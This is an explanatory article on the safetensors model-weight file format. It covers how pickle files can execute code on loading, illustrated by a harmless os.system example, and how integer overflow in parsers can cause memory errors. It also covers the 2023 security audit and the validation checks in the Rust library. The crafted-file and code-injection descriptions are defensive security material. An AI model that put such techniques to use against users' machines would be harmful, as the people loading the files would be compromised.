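# Safetensors: the design of the model file format, its 2023 security audit, and the memory safety of its parsers

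## Why can opening a model file be dangerous?

Safetensors is a file format for the weights of machine-learning models, the numbers that a model learns in training. Hugging Face, which runs the largest public website for sharing models, released it in September 2022 to replace formats that can run code when someone opens a file. It is now the default format on that website, the Hugging Face Hub. Hugging Face announced the project's move to a neutral owner, the Linux Foundation, in *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026).

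A model's weights are stored in tensors, which are multi-dimensional arrays of numbers. A 16 by 17 tensor, for instance, is a table with 16 rows and 17 columns. A large model can have hundreds of tensors holding billions of numbers, and each tensor has a name so that a program can put it in the right place. To run the model, a program also needs the architecture, which is the code or description that fixes which layers the model has and how numbers pass through them. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes model files that hold everything needed to rebuild the model from those that hold only the weights and leave the user to supply the rest. Safetensors files hold only the weights.

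Most people who use a large model did not train it. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how engineers and companies avoid the expense of training from scratch by starting from models that somebody else has trained, which they either run as they are or train a little further. The Hub had 2.7 million models in April 2026, according to *PickleFuzzer* (2026). Anyone can upload one, and the person who downloads it may know nothing about the uploader beyond an account name.

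### Pickle: a file made of instructions

Before a program can use a downloaded model, it has to turn the file's bytes back into objects in memory, a step called deserialization. Most machine-learning software is written in Python, which comes with a module called pickle that can save almost any Python object and load it later. PyTorch, the main library for building models, adopted pickle for saving them, so for years most shared models were pickle files.

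Rebuilding an object of a programmer-defined class may take code, and pickle does not store code. According to Python's *pickle* documentation, a function or class goes into the file by name only, and the loader imports it from the modules on the machine where it is running. A class can also define a method, `__reduce__`, which returns a function and the arguments to call it with. Pickle writes the function's name and the arguments into the file, and the loader makes the call. Kellas and colleagues give a harmless example, a tensor class whose `__reduce__` method returns a file-reading function and the name of a file. Loading the pickle runs that function, which fetches the weights.

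A pickle file is a small program that runs on a virtual machine, which is described in comments in Python's source code. The machine runs each instruction, called an opcode, once, from first to last. It keeps the objects it is working on in a stack, where instructions add or remove items at the top, and it has a second store for objects it will need again. It has no loops, conditions or arithmetic.

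Python's documentation includes a harmless demonstration of why it isn't. The whole file is one short string, in which `\n` stands for a line break:

`cos\nsystem\n(S'echo hello world'\ntR.`

| Bytes | Opcode | What the machine does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| `cos\nsystem\n` | GLOBAL (`c`) | Imports the function `system` from the module `os` | `os.system` |
| `(` | MARK | Adds a marker | `os.system`, marker |
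| `S'echo hello world'\n` | STRING (`S`) | Adds the text | `os.system`, marker, text |
| `t` | TUPLE | Gathers everything above the marker into one list of arguments | `os.system`, arguments |
| `R` | REDUCE | Takes both off the stack, calls the function with the arguments, and adds the result | `0` |
| `.` | STOP | Returns the top object to the program that asked for the file | empty |

The function `os.system` runs a line of text as an operating system command. Here the command prints "hello world", and the 0 is the operating system's code for success. The program that loaded the file gets back this 0 instead of a model, but the command has already run.

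An attacker would choose a different command and would also return a real model. Trail of Bits' *Never a dill moment* (2021) showed that this takes little work. The security firm, which reviewed safetensors two years later, published a tool that inserts code into an existing pickle file. In its first example, the inserted code printed a message and the original list then loaded as normal. In another, code inserted into a PyTorch model listed the files in the current directory and sent them to a remote server. Trail of Bits also noted that an attacker can sometimes do without REDUCE, because importing a module runs its top-level code.

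The file contains the name `os.system` and some text, but the function itself comes with Python. Security researchers call such a function a deserialization gadget, meaning code already on the victim's machine that a crafted file can make the deserializer call. Much of the research on gadgets concerns Java. *An In-depth Study of Java Deserialization Remote-Code Execution Exploits and Vulnerabilities* (2022) describes attackers who chain several gadgets, each calling the next, until the last does something harmful. With pickle, one gadget can be enough, because the file can name the harmful function directly.

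The Java study places the vulnerability in the application that deserializes an attacker's bytes, rather than in the gadget. The maintainers of Scala, a language that runs on the same platform as Java, take the same view in *Deserialization Security and Gadget Chains*, because an attacker can replace a removed gadget with another. The argument seems at least as strong for Python, where `os.system` is an ordinary function that legitimate programs use and where a pickle file can access anything importable.

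Security specialists had long known about this danger. In *Automated Discovery of Deserialization Gadget Chains*, Haken writes that such flaws were understood by 2006 at the latest and that a 2015 conference talk, "Marshalling Pickles", made them prominent. Even earlier, with version 2.3 in 2003, Python's developers abandoned "any pretense" that loading pickles from untrusted parties might be safe, according to comments in the source code. The documentation now opens with a warning: "The pickle module is not secure. Only unpickle data you trust."

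Kellas and colleagues cite malicious pickle models on the Hub that stole credentials, collected details of the victim's system, or opened a connection that let the attacker issue commands. Nearly all the malicious models researchers have found there are pickle files.

It is harder to say how many people are still exposed. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle models in 44.9% of Hub repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads. Those repositories had 2.1 billion downloads a month, but about 1.7 billion of these went to repositories that also offered a safetensors copy, so people must have loaded fewer pickles than the total implies. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, looked only at popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle in 929 of 10,023, or 9.3%, including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. The two percentages suggest that new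 projects mostly avoid pickle while many older pickle models remain in use, but they don't measure a decline, because the first covers repositories of every age and the second only those created in one year. PyTorch now also loads pickles by default through a restricted reader that blocks most functions.

### A file with false sizes

A program can fail badly when it reads a model file, even if the file's format has no opcodes. Such a file holds numbers, preceded by a short description of how many there are and how to arrange them. Nothing in it can refer to a function, but the program uses a figure from the file to decide how much memory to use.

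A buffer is a stretch of memory that a program has reserved. If the program reads past the end of the buffer (an out-of-bounds read), it may crash or pick up neighbouring data, which might include a password or another user's data. If it writes past the end (an out-of-bounds write), it overwrites the neighbouring data. The *Secure by Design Alert* from the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists corrupted data, leaked data, crashes, and the execution of an attacker's code as possible results. Even a file that contains only numbers can lead to code execution, because the neighbouring memory may hold the address of the next piece of code to run, and an attacker who can overwrite that address can make the program run different code. Memory safety means that a program never reads or writes outside the memory it was given.

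The natural defence is to check the sizes first, but integer overflow can make such a check accept sizes it should reject. Computers usually store whole numbers in a fixed number of bits. Eight bits, for example, can hold the values 0 to 255, and a calculation that goes past 255 wraps round and starts again from 0.

Suppose a toy format uses one byte for the number of rows, one byte for the number of columns, and then one byte for each number in the table. An attacker writes a file that states 16 rows and 17 columns. The table should take up

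16 × 17 = 272 bytes.

In binary, 272 is 1 0001 0000, which has nine digits. If the parser, the code that reads the file, stores the result in an 8-bit variable, the leading 1 is lost and 0001 0000 remains, which is 16, or 272 − 256.

The result depends on the parser. One parser might reserve a buffer of 16 bytes and then copy in the table row by row, 16 rows of 17 bytes each. The first 16 bytes fit, but the other 256 land in memory that belongs to something else, which is an out-of-bounds write. Another parser might copy nothing and only check that the file contains 16 bytes of data. The attacker has supplied exactly 16, so the check passes, and the parser returns a table of 16 rows and 17 columns with only 16 bytes behind it. When the program reads the last entry, number 271 counting from 0, it goes far beyond the end of the data, which stops at number 15.

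Real parsers mostly use 64-bit numbers, which wrap at 2⁶⁴, roughly 18 billion billion. Real tensors are far smaller than that, but an attacker can put a false, much larger size in the description. A stated shape of 2³² by 2³² has exactly 2⁶⁴ entries, which comes to 0 in 64-bit arithmetic.

The non-profit MITRE lists this pattern as *CWE-680* in its catalogue of software weaknesses. The entry's example is a program that reserves 10 kilobytes of memory for each image in a list. If there are enough images, the calculated total wraps around to a smaller number, so the program reserves too little memory, and later code treats the list as full-sized. According to the entry, the weakness is often prevalent in C and C++, which leave such checks to the programmer.

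### The format and the parser

Pickle files can be dangerous because they can contain instructions to call functions. Even a loader with no bugs will call `os.system` if the file contains that instruction, because calling functions is part of loading a pickle correctly. Trail of Bits observed that the pickle machine keeps its instructions separate from the data it can write to. This design guards against memory corruption, but it doesn't stop the attack in the table above, which requires no memory error.

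The danger of the 16-by-17 file comes from how a parser is written, since the toy format can hold only two sizes and some numbers. A careful parser would do the multiplication in a wider variable or reject any product above 255, and the same file that corrupts one program's memory would produce an error message in another.

Replacing an expressive format with a plainer one removes the first danger for everyone who switches, but not the second. Every parser of the plainer format needs its own checks, and whoever writes a new parser can leave them out.

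Formats that store data rather than programs can also be unsafe. Digregorio and colleagues found six previously unknown flaws in model-sharing tools that advertised their security, each of which let an attacker run code. They take this as evidence against the common belief that data-based formats, such as the text format JSON, are safe for sharing complete models. A description of a complete model has to specify which objects the loader should build, so even plain text can lead the loader to run code. Kellas and colleagues tie a format's security to how much its operations can express, which is a better guide than whether the file looks like a program.

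### Why Hugging Face built a new format

In its 2026 announcement, Hugging Face traces safetensors to the first danger, saying there was a need for a way to store and share weights that could not execute arbitrary code. The company considers the risk of pickle acceptable when machine learning was "still budding", but unacceptable once sharing models openly had become central to the field. According to the library's README on Docs.rs, the Rust documentation site, the main reason for the project was to remove the need for pickle in PyTorch.

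*Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, a joint post by Hugging Face, the research group EleutherAI and the company Stability AI, explains that security specialists knew about pickle's risks but the wider machine-learning community largely did not. Hugging Face was running a site where anyone could upload a file. It already scanned those files, but could only flag the suspicious ones. When Qin and colleagues later ran PickleScan, the scanner that Hugging Face uses, on 706 harmless models, it wrongly flagged 177 of them.

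In January 2021, Trail of Bits reported its concerns about pickle to PyTorch's maintainers, who offered to consider more warnings but said users were responsible for checking where a model came from. Trail of Bits thought this insufficient and recommended abandoning pickle altogether for an existing encoding such as JSON. Hugging Face also looked at existing formats but found none that met all its requirements.

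The company wanted speed as well as safety, and according to the joint post, loading from safetensors is around 100 times faster on a CPU. The company also wanted lazy loading, which lets a program read only the part of a model it needs. Lazy loading requires the file to state where each tensor begins and ends, and a parser that uses those positions without checking them is open to the second danger.

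## How is a safetensors file laid out, and what does it leave out?

A safetensors file has three parts in a fixed order. The first eight bytes hold a whole number, N. The next N bytes are the header, which is text that lists the tensors and gives the position of each. The rest of the file is the data section, which contains only the tensors' numbers. The written rules take up less than a page of the library's README, Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*.

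Headers vary in length, so a program needs N to know where the header ends. In *model.safetensors file's tensors are all odd aligned causing performance issues*, iankronquist posted the opening bytes of a model from the Hub. Its header is 38,613 bytes long and describes more than 3.5 gigabytes of tensors. N is little-endian, meaning its least significant byte comes first. Since 38,613 is 150 × 256 + 213, the file begins with the bytes 213 and 150, followed by six zeros.

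The header is in JSON, which arranges data as pairs of a name and a value. Each tensor has an entry under its own name, with three fields:

- `dtype` is the type of number, such as `I32` for 32-bit integers or `F32` for 32-bit numbers with a fractional part.
- `shape` is the length of each dimension, so a table with 2 rows and 3 columns has the shape `[2,3]`.
- `data_offsets` is a pair of positions, BEGIN and END, in bytes from the start of the data section. END is the position just after the tensor's last byte, so the tensor takes up END − BEGIN bytes.

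The header may also have a `__metadata__` entry for notes about the file. Its values must be text, so a number has to be written as a string. Hugging Face's *Metadata Parsing* shows part of the header of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The only note there gives the "format" as "pt", for PyTorch.

### An 84-byte file

The comments in *tensor.rs*, the main source file of the Rust library, include a complete safetensors file. It contains one tensor, `test`, a 2 by 2 table of 32-bit integers that are all zero. This is its header:

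`{"test":{"dtype":"I32","shape":[2,2],"data_offsets":[0,16]}}`

| Position in the file | Bytes | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | 60, then seven zeros | N: the header is 60 bytes long |
| 8 to 67 | The JSON text, one byte per character | The header |
| 68 to 83 | Sixteen zeros | The numbers in `test` |

A program that opens this file reads the first eight bytes and gets 60. It then reads the next 60 bytes as JSON and finds an entry for `test`. The shape gives 2 × 2 = 4 numbers, and an `I32` takes up 4 bytes, so the tensor needs

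4 × 4 = 16 bytes.

That agrees with `data_offsets`, where END − BEGIN is also 16. The data section starts at byte 8 + 60 = 68, so the tensor occupies bytes 68 through 83, which are the last bytes of the 84-byte file.

With all zeros you can't see the order of the numbers. If the first row were 1 and 2 and the second row 3 and 4, the data section would be, in hexadecimal,

`01 00 00 00 02 00 00 00 03 00 00 00 04 00 00 00`

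Each number is little-endian, like N, and the rows are stored one after another, in row-major order. A program can read the second row alone by going straight to byte 76.

The positions count from the start of the data section, not the start of the file. mmapped.blog's *Transposing tensor files* (2024) explains that positions counted from the start of the file would depend on the length of the header, which depends on the positions. In the 84-byte file, for example, replacing `[0,16]` with `[68,84]` would make the header one character longer, so the data would start at byte 69 and both numbers would be wrong. With positions counted from the data section, every reader has to add 8 + N to each one.

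The library itself would add spaces to the end of this header until its length is a multiple of 8, making the header 64 bytes and the file 88. It also puts the tensors with the widest numbers first. Both steps help each number start at a multiple of its own size, where processors handle it best. But the padding is optional, so a parser can't count on aligned data. The model that iankronquist examined has no padding, and its data section starts at byte 38,621. All its two-byte numbers therefore sit at odd positions, which can slow down a program that uses the file in place.

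### Why the file can't call a function

An attacker can put anything in a file, so safety depends on what the parser does with each part. N, the shapes and the offsets are whole numbers that the parser uses to find and measure the header and the tensors. The `dtype` must come from a fixed list, which has twenty entries in *tensor.rs*. If an attacker writes `os.system` as the `dtype`, the library reports an error.

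Tensor names and the notes in `__metadata__` are free text, so they can contain the words `os.system`. Unlike pickle, safetensors has no opcodes that could act on that text. The parser only stores it and compares tensor names with those the program requests. If the data section contained working machine code, the parser would return it as an array of numbers.

Nothing in the file can make the parser look up a function, class or module, so an attacker cannot reach a deserialization gadget. This follows from the rules of the format, so it is true of every parser that keeps to them. (A program could import a module named in `__metadata__`, but the danger would then come from that program.) A careless parser can still mishandle the whole numbers in the file, just as it can with the 16 by 17 table.

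### What the format cannot store

In the README's comparison of file formats, safetensors fails only the test for "flexibility", which is whether a file can carry custom code that works later with no extra effort. Only pickle and the format of PaddlePaddle, a Chinese machine-learning library, pass it outright. They are also the only two that fail the safety test, almost certainly because they can carry code.

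The file therefore can't hold custom objects or the model's architecture. GPT-2's file has a tensor named `h.10.ln_1.weight` with 768 numbers, but no instructions for using them. The benefit is that the file doesn't depend on any one library. EleutherAI and its partners pointed out in 2023 that PyTorch and TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, can load the same file.

Safetensors also doesn't store strides. A stride is the number of entries a program must advance in memory to move one step along a dimension. In the table with rows 1, 2 and 3, 4, moving one column to the right means advancing one entry, and moving one row down means advancing two. If a program swaps these strides, it reads the same memory as a table with rows 1, 3 and 2, 4. PyTorch uses strides to transpose or slice a tensor without copying it. A safetensors file can't record them, so a program has to put the numbers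 in row order before saving them. The README's author had "yet to see a case" where storing strides seemed useful. Omitting them also helps safety, because a tensor's size then depends only on its shape and number type, and a parser can check it by multiplication.

Two names in a safetensors file can't refer to the same stored numbers. Many language models use one matrix for both input and output words, and PyTorch keeps a single copy under two names. Hugging Face's *Torch shared tensors* gives three reasons for not supporting this. First, TensorFlow has no such sharing. Second, a program that loads tensors one at a time can't reconnect them afterwards, because it may already have moved the first one to another device. Third, PyTorch's way of saving shared memory can make files much larger than necessary. In the documentation's example, saving one row of a 100 by 100 tensor produces a 41-kilobyte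 file when 400 bytes would be enough. Hugging Face's workaround is a saving function that keeps one of the names and drops the others, so some tensors appear to be missing when the file's contents are listed.

### What each rule is for

N is a 64-bit number, so it could specify a header of up to 18 billion billion bytes. The library rejects any header over 100 million bytes, because parsing an enormous JSON text could tie up the computer. PyTorch's project page for safetensors describes the danger as running out of memory. The limit is about 2,600 times the size of the header in iankronquist's model, and it leaves room for 250,000 tensors at 400 bytes per entry. The README lists the limit as a benefit of the library, not as a rule of the format, so someone writing a parser from the rules alone could easily miss it.

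The ban on overlaps also limits memory use. Suppose a header listed the same gigabyte of data under 1,000 names. A program that made a separate copy for each name would need 1,000 gigabytes of memory to load a one-gigabyte file. According to the README, loading a file without overlaps should never take more memory than the size of the file. A test in *tensor.rs* builds a small version of this attack, with ten names for the same 16 bytes, and confirms that the library rejects it.

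The documentation on shared tensors can be consistent with this, even though it describes sharing as harmless and the decision against it as open to change. Sharing uses no extra memory if the loader gives out one copy under several names, but the attack works on a loader that makes a separate copy for each name. If Hugging Face ever allowed sharing, every parser would have to give out a single copy.

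The format also forbids gaps. The first tensor must start at offset 0, each later tensor must start where the previous one ended, and the last must end at the end of the file. Otherwise, the unclaimed bytes could hold a second file in another format, and two programs could interpret the same file differently. This rule makes the offsets nearly redundant, because a parser that knew the order of the tensors could calculate them from the shapes and number types. But storing the offsets lets the parser check that each tensor's size matches its shape and number type.

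Some of these rules were not written down at first. In January 2023 the README, Hugging Face's *safetensors 0.2.8*, described the format in a few lines that did not mention gaps. Its sample entry called the position field `offsets`, while the package's own summary called it `data_offsets`. That March, the Trail of Bits review, *EleutherAI, Hugging Face Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023), described the format as "underspecified" and listed questions that the text left open. The README now covers them. Tensors with no entries, such as one of shape `[2,0]`, are legal because PyTorch, TensorFlow and NumPy (the standard Python library for arrays) accept them. A tensor may also contain infinity or NaN ("not a number") because the library doesn't check the values.

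### Reading only what you need

Because the header comes first, lazy loading is simple, and Hugging Face's documentation shows how to do it over the internet. The program requests bytes 0 to 7 from the server, calculates N from them, and requests the next N bytes. These contain the name, type and shape of every tensor, so the program can read them without downloading any tensors. The Hub uses this method to display information about models. In GPT-2's file, `h.10.ln_1.weight` has the offsets 223,154,176 and 223,157,248. Adding 8 + N to each gives the tensor's start and end positions in the file, so the program can fetch just those 3,072 bytes out of about 548 million.

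Lazy loading also works within a tensor. Hugging Face's *Safetensors* gives an example of a program that opens a large tensor, checks its shape and then reads only some of the columns. Companies split large models across several GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing, and each GPU needs only its own share of every tensor. Without partial reading, somebody has to prepare a separate set of files for each way of dividing the model.

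The README's main evidence is the loading time of BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion weights, or about 350 gigabytes. Loading it onto eight GPUs took 10 minutes with ordinary PyTorch files and 45 seconds with safetensors. This is an early claim by the project itself, already in the README of January 2023, which gives no details of the disks or software settings. Lazy loading probably explains much of the gain, but the loader and the disk matter too. In tests by NVIDIA, which was promoting its own loader, NVIDIA's loader was faster than the standard safetensors one, and its time for a 15-gigabyte model fell from 14.34 to 7.53 seconds with a different type of disk and different settings.

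Hugging Face also advertises the format as "zero-copy". A program normally reads a file into one area of memory and then copies the contents to where it wants them. The data section already stores numbers in the form the computer uses, so a program can instead ask the operating system to make the file appear as part of its memory, which is called memory mapping. The README acknowledges that the data must still move from disk to memory, and then to the GPU if there is one, so only a file that the operating system already has in memory loads without copying. The program also always has to parse the header. The README's January 2023 version qualified the claim further, because PyTorch programs expect to be able to change their tensors, and those changes should not accidentally alter the file.

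### The alternatives

The README's author called the comparison of formats a "very personal and probably biased view". These are five of its ten rows, as they stood in August 2023 in Hugging Face's *safetensors*:

| Format | Safe | Zero-copy | Lazy loading | No size limit | Control of layout | Flexibility | bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle (PyTorch) | no | no | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
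| HDF5 (TensorFlow) | yes | no | yes | yes | partly | partly | no |
| Protocol Buffers (ONNX) | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |
| NumPy | yes | unsure | unsure | no | yes | no | no |
| Safetensors | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |

Control of layout is the ability to keep each tensor's data together, so that a lazy loader doesn't have to jump around the file. Bfloat16 is a 16-bit number type that many large models use.

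Two of the alternatives have limits that rule them out for large models. Protocol Buffers, Google's general-purpose format for structured data, can't hold more than 2 gigabytes per file, and BLOOM is about 175 times that size. ONNX users, whose model format is based on Protocol Buffers, keep the tensors in a second file to avoid the limit. NumPy's formats don't support bfloat16. One of them, npz, is a compressed archive, which makes it vulnerable to zip bombs, small files that expand to an enormous size. A safetensors file can't expand this way because its data must take up exactly as many bytes as the tensor shapes require.

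HDF5, a format for large scientific datasets, was the closest alternative, and the author thought it "a great fit otherwise". He objected that TensorFlow's developers now seemed to discourage it and that its library had a record of use-after-free bugs, in which a program keeps using memory it has already freed. The table still gives HDF5 a "yes" for safety, because that column covers only whether a format by design lets a file from a stranger run code, not how well its parser is written.

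The author also compared parsers by size. HDF5 had 210,000 lines of code and safetensors about 400. A shorter program is easier to check, but these figures slightly overstate safetensors' advantage, because HDF5 does far more and the 400 lines leave out `serde_json`, the separate library that parses the JSON. The README still gives the 400-line figure, which dates from January 2023 or earlier, but *tensor.rs* alone now has nearly 900 lines, counting comments but not tests.

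### Complaints about the header

The README calls the choice of JSON "pretty arbitrary". People can read JSON, and it takes up very little space and time compared with the tensors. Dahlgren and colleagues wanted Hugging Face to replace it with a purpose-built binary header, because JSON parsers disagree about unusual input. They also recommended that, before the format spread any further, Hugging Face add a version number and a signature, which is a fixed sequence of bytes at the start of the file that identifies its type.

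mmapped.blog made the last complaint again in November 2024, along with some practical ones. A program has to know the size of every tensor before it can write the header, so it must go through the model twice. Adding a tensor later means rewriting the whole file. The article proposes moving the header to the end, and its author could think of no disadvantage. There is at least one: a program that receives the file over a network from start to finish could not make sense of any tensor until the last bytes arrived.

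When Hugging Face handed the project over in April 2026, it stressed that the format had not changed and that existing files would still work. New number types are added as new names for the `dtype` field. Version 0.8.0, which Patry, Georges and De Kok released in June 2026, added two more 8-bit types for AMD's chips. Older versions of the library reject files that use these types because those versions don't include the new names.

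The same release departed from the library's README, which requires the header to begin with an opening brace, `{`. In *tensor.rs*, the check for this is only a comment, with a note to add it in version 0.4.0, which came out in October 2023. According to the release notes in dependabot's *Bump safetensors from 0.7.0 to 0.8.0* (2026), the library now deliberately accepts blank space before the brace so that future versions can align the data with the blocks in which computers manage memory. A parser that strictly follows the README would reject a file with that space.

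## What does the Rust library check before it hands over a tensor?

Two functions in *safetensors/tensor.rs* enforce most of these rules. The first, `read_metadata`, takes the bytes of a whole file and turns the header into a list of tensors. The second, `validate`, checks the numbers in that list against one another. A Rust program that loads a file through the library can't get any tensor until both functions succeed.

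The details below are for version 0.7.0, which still made up 28.9% of downloads of Hugging Face's Python package in the autumn of 2026, compared with 62.5% for version 0.8.0. The size calculation seems to be the same in both versions. According to *safetensors-poc*, a May 2026 bug report on a development version of 0.8.0, `validate` still checks its multiplications for overflow.

### Reading the header

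Call the length of the file L. The library goes through these steps in order and stops at the first failure:

| What the library does | Condition | Error if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the first eight bytes as N | L ≥ 8 | `HeaderTooSmall` |
| Compares N with the cap | N ≤ 100,000,000 | `HeaderTooLarge` |
| Takes the next N bytes as the header | 8 + N ≤ L | `InvalidHeaderLength` |
| Reads the header as text | The bytes are valid UTF-8, the standard encoding for text | `InvalidHeader` |
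| Parses the text as JSON | Every entry has the right fields | `InvalidHeaderDeserialization` |
| Sorts the tensors by offset and runs `validate` | The offsets and sizes agree | One of four errors, described below |
| Compares the end of the last tensor with the length of the file | The data section ends there too | `MetadataIncompleteBuffer` |

One of the library's tests takes a valid file and changes the last three of its first eight bytes to 255, which makes N about 18 billion billion. The library compares N with the cap before it reads any of the header, so it rejects this file almost at once. The cap also applies to saving, so the library won't write a header that is too long for it to read.

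N can be below the cap and still be wrong. Another test uses a file of only eight bytes, which set N to 60. The library extracts the header with `get`, a Rust method that returns the part of a buffer between two positions, or nothing if either position is out of range. Here `get` returns nothing, so the library reports `InvalidHeaderLength`.

As it parses the JSON, the library checks that each field holds the right kind of value: a name from the fixed list for `dtype`, a list of whole numbers for `shape`, and exactly two whole numbers for `data_offsets`. It returns an error if a dimension is −1 or 2.5, or if an entry has no `shape`. On a 64-bit computer, the remaining steps therefore only handle whole numbers from 0 to 2⁶⁴ − 1.

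### The size and offset rules

The entries in a JSON header can come in any order, and according to a comment in the code, earlier versions of the library sorted tensors only by name. The library therefore sorts them by start offset and then by end offset. The tie-break matters for empty tensors, because one with the offsets `[16,16]` has to come before one with `[16,32]`, or it would seem to start in the wrong place.

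Number the sorted tensors from 1 to k, and let sᵢ and eᵢ be the start and end of tensor i. The format's rules against gaps and overlaps become four conditions:

- s₁ = 0.
- sᵢ₊₁ = eᵢ for every tensor but the last.
- eᵢ ≥ sᵢ, so no tensor ends before it starts.
- eₖ = L − 8 − N, which is the length of the data section.

If any of the first three fails, `validate` reports `InvalidOffset`. `validate` has no access to the file's length, so `read_metadata` checks the last condition afterwards. Since the positions never decrease and the final one is the end of the data, every tensor lies inside the data section, and every byte there belongs to exactly one tensor.

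The offsets must also match the shape. For a tensor with dimensions d₁ to dₘ and b bits per number, the condition is

eᵢ − sᵢ = (d₁ × d₂ × … × dₘ × b) / 8

and the error is `TensorInvalidInfo`. The calculation is in bits because some newer number types are smaller than a byte. Two 4-bit numbers fill one byte, but three take up 12 bits, or a byte and a half. The library rejects such a tensor with `MisalignedSlice`, and Hugging Face's README says only that special functions for these types may come later. A tensor with the shape `[]` has no dimensions to multiply. The product starts from 1, so the library treats it as a single number.

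The multiplications use `checked_mul`, a Rust function that returns nothing when the result doesn't fit in its variable. The library then reports `ValidationOverflow`. To see why this matters, suppose an attacker gives a tensor of 32-bit integers the shape `[4,4611686018427387905]` and the offsets `[0,16]`. The second dimension is 2⁶² + 1, so the number of entries is

4 × (2⁶² + 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 4.

In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, this product wraps around to 4. Four 32-bit integers take up 16 bytes, which matches the size given by the offsets. A parser that multiplied without checking for overflow, as the library did at the time of the 2023 review, would accept a tensor with a declared shape of 18 billion billion numbers but only 16 bytes of data.

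The library multiplies the dimensions from left to right, so whether it accepts some empty tensors depends on where the 0 is in the shape. It accepts `[0,1099511627776,1099511627776]` because the product is 0 from the start. If the 0 comes last, the product of the first two dimensions overflows and the library returns an error. A real model is unlikely to trigger this error or to reach the size limit for a single tensor, which is almost 2⁶¹ bytes, or about 2.3 billion gigabytes.

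The library runs `validate` twice on every file. The function that builds the list of tensors calls it once, and `read_metadata` calls it again to obtain eₖ. The first call also protects programs that build the list without `read_metadata`, such as one that has fetched only the header over the internet. Such a program gets every check except the comparison with the length of the file.

### The 84-byte file and six altered copies

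The 84-byte file from the previous section passes every check. N is 60, well below the cap, and the only tensor, `test`, has the shape `[2,2]` and the offsets `[0,16]`. Its 32-bit numbers take up (2 × 2 × 32) / 8 = 16 bytes, which matches the offsets. L − 8 − N = 84 − 8 − 60 is also 16, so the tensor ends where the file does.

Each of the following copies has a different change. None of the changes alters the length of the header, so N is still 60.

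| Change | What the library finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offsets `[4,16]` | The first tensor starts at 4 instead of 0 | `InvalidOffset` |
| Shape `[2,3]` | The shape needs 24 bytes, but the offsets give 16 | `TensorInvalidInfo` |
| Last two bytes missing | The tensor ends at 16, but the data section ends at 14 | `MetadataIncompleteBuffer` |
| 34 extra bytes at the end | The tensor ends at 16, but the data section ends at 50 | `MetadataIncompleteBuffer` |
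| Shape `[2,3]` and offsets `[0,24]` | The tensor ends at 24, but the data section ends at 16 | `MetadataIncompleteBuffer` |
| Shape `[4,1]` | The shape needs 16 bytes, and the offsets give 16 | Accepted |

The library needs the length of the file to catch the error in the copy with the shape `[2,3]` and the offsets `[0,24]`. The header is consistent, since six 32-bit numbers take up 24 bytes, so `validate` accepts it. The library detects that eight of those bytes are missing only through the comparison with L.

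The library accepts the shape `[4,1]` because a table with four rows and one column takes up as much space as one with two rows and two columns. It would also accept `F32` in place of `I32`, and the program would then read the integers as floating-point numbers. The checks only test whether a header is consistent with itself and with the length of the file. To confirm that the header describes the model the user wanted, a program still has to compare the names, shapes and number types with those that the model's architecture requires.

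The error messages are fairly specific. `InvalidOffset`, for instance, includes the name of the tensor at fault, though that name isn't always informative. In the library's test with ten names for the same 16 bytes, the name in the error is random, according to a comment in the code. All ten entries have the same offsets, so sorting can't put them in a fixed order, and the error includes the name of whichever comes second.

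### What Rust adds underneath

If the library's authors had forgotten one of these checks, false offsets could reach the line of code that picks out a tensor's bytes:

`&self.data[info.data_offsets.0..info.data_offsets.1]`

Whenever Rust runs a line like this, it checks both positions against the length of the buffer. If either is out of range, the program panics, meaning it stops in a controlled way with an error message. In C, the equivalent line would normally compute an address and read whatever was there.

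Without the comparison with L, the library would accept the copy with the shape `[2,3]` and the offsets `[0,24]`. It would then panic when the program tried to read `test`, because position 24 is past the end of the 16-byte data section. The program would never read or overwrite the neighbouring memory, but the panic could still be a serious problem for a company whose server loads models for customers, since an attacker could stop the server by uploading such a file.

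Rust also controls how long a program can use the data. When a program requests a tensor, it receives a `TensorView`, which holds the number type, the shape and a reference to the tensor's bytes in the original buffer. The compiler rejects a program that might use that reference after freeing the buffer. This rules out the use-after-free bugs that the README criticizes in HDF5, at least in code that the compiler can check.

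Rust gives less protection against integer overflow. Debug builds, which programmers usually use during development, panic when a calculation overflows. Release builds, which users usually run, omit that check for speed, so the result wraps around silently unless the programmer turns the check back on or uses a function such as `checked_mul`. If the program then uses the wrong result as a buffer index, the bounds check still applies. The greater risk is that a wrong size passes a check that the correct size would fail.

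This explains how the 2023 review by Dahlgren and colleagues could rate the library's arithmetic "weak" but its memory safety and error handling "strong". They rated the arithmetic weak because the library mostly did calculations on untrusted numbers without checking them, which they expected to cause unreliable behaviour and panics.

Version 0.7.0 still has some unchecked calculations. One is in the file length check, where the code compares eₖ + 8 + N with L. An attacker can make this sum overflow by listing eight tensors of 2⁶¹ − 1 bytes each. The last one ends at 2⁶⁴ − 8, so adding 8 wraps the total to 0, and adding N gives N. But the file is at least 8 + N bytes long, so the values don't match and the library correctly reports an error.

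No other choice of sizes would help the attacker. For a wrapped sum to equal L, eₖ would have to be

2⁶⁴ + (L − 8 − N).

L − 8 − N is already guaranteed to be at least 0, so eₖ would have to be at least 2⁶⁴, which is too large for a 64-bit variable. A release build therefore always gives the right answer here, while a debug build would panic at the addition.

`TensorView::new` also contains an unchecked multiplication. Programs call this function to describe their own tensors, for instance before saving them. Loading a file doesn't use it, but according to the May 2026 bug report, a program can panic if it passes the function a shape supplied by an attacker.

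### Where unsafe Rust comes in

The compiler can't verify some operations, so programmers must put them in a block marked `unsafe` and take responsibility for memory safety there. In March 2023, Dahlgren and colleagues found no unsafe code in the Rust library and a little in the Python bindings, the layer through which Python programs use the library. All of it involved memory mapping. In version 0.7.0, the word `unsafe` appears only once in *tensor.rs*, in an example for other programmers that maps a file into memory and then passes it to the library.

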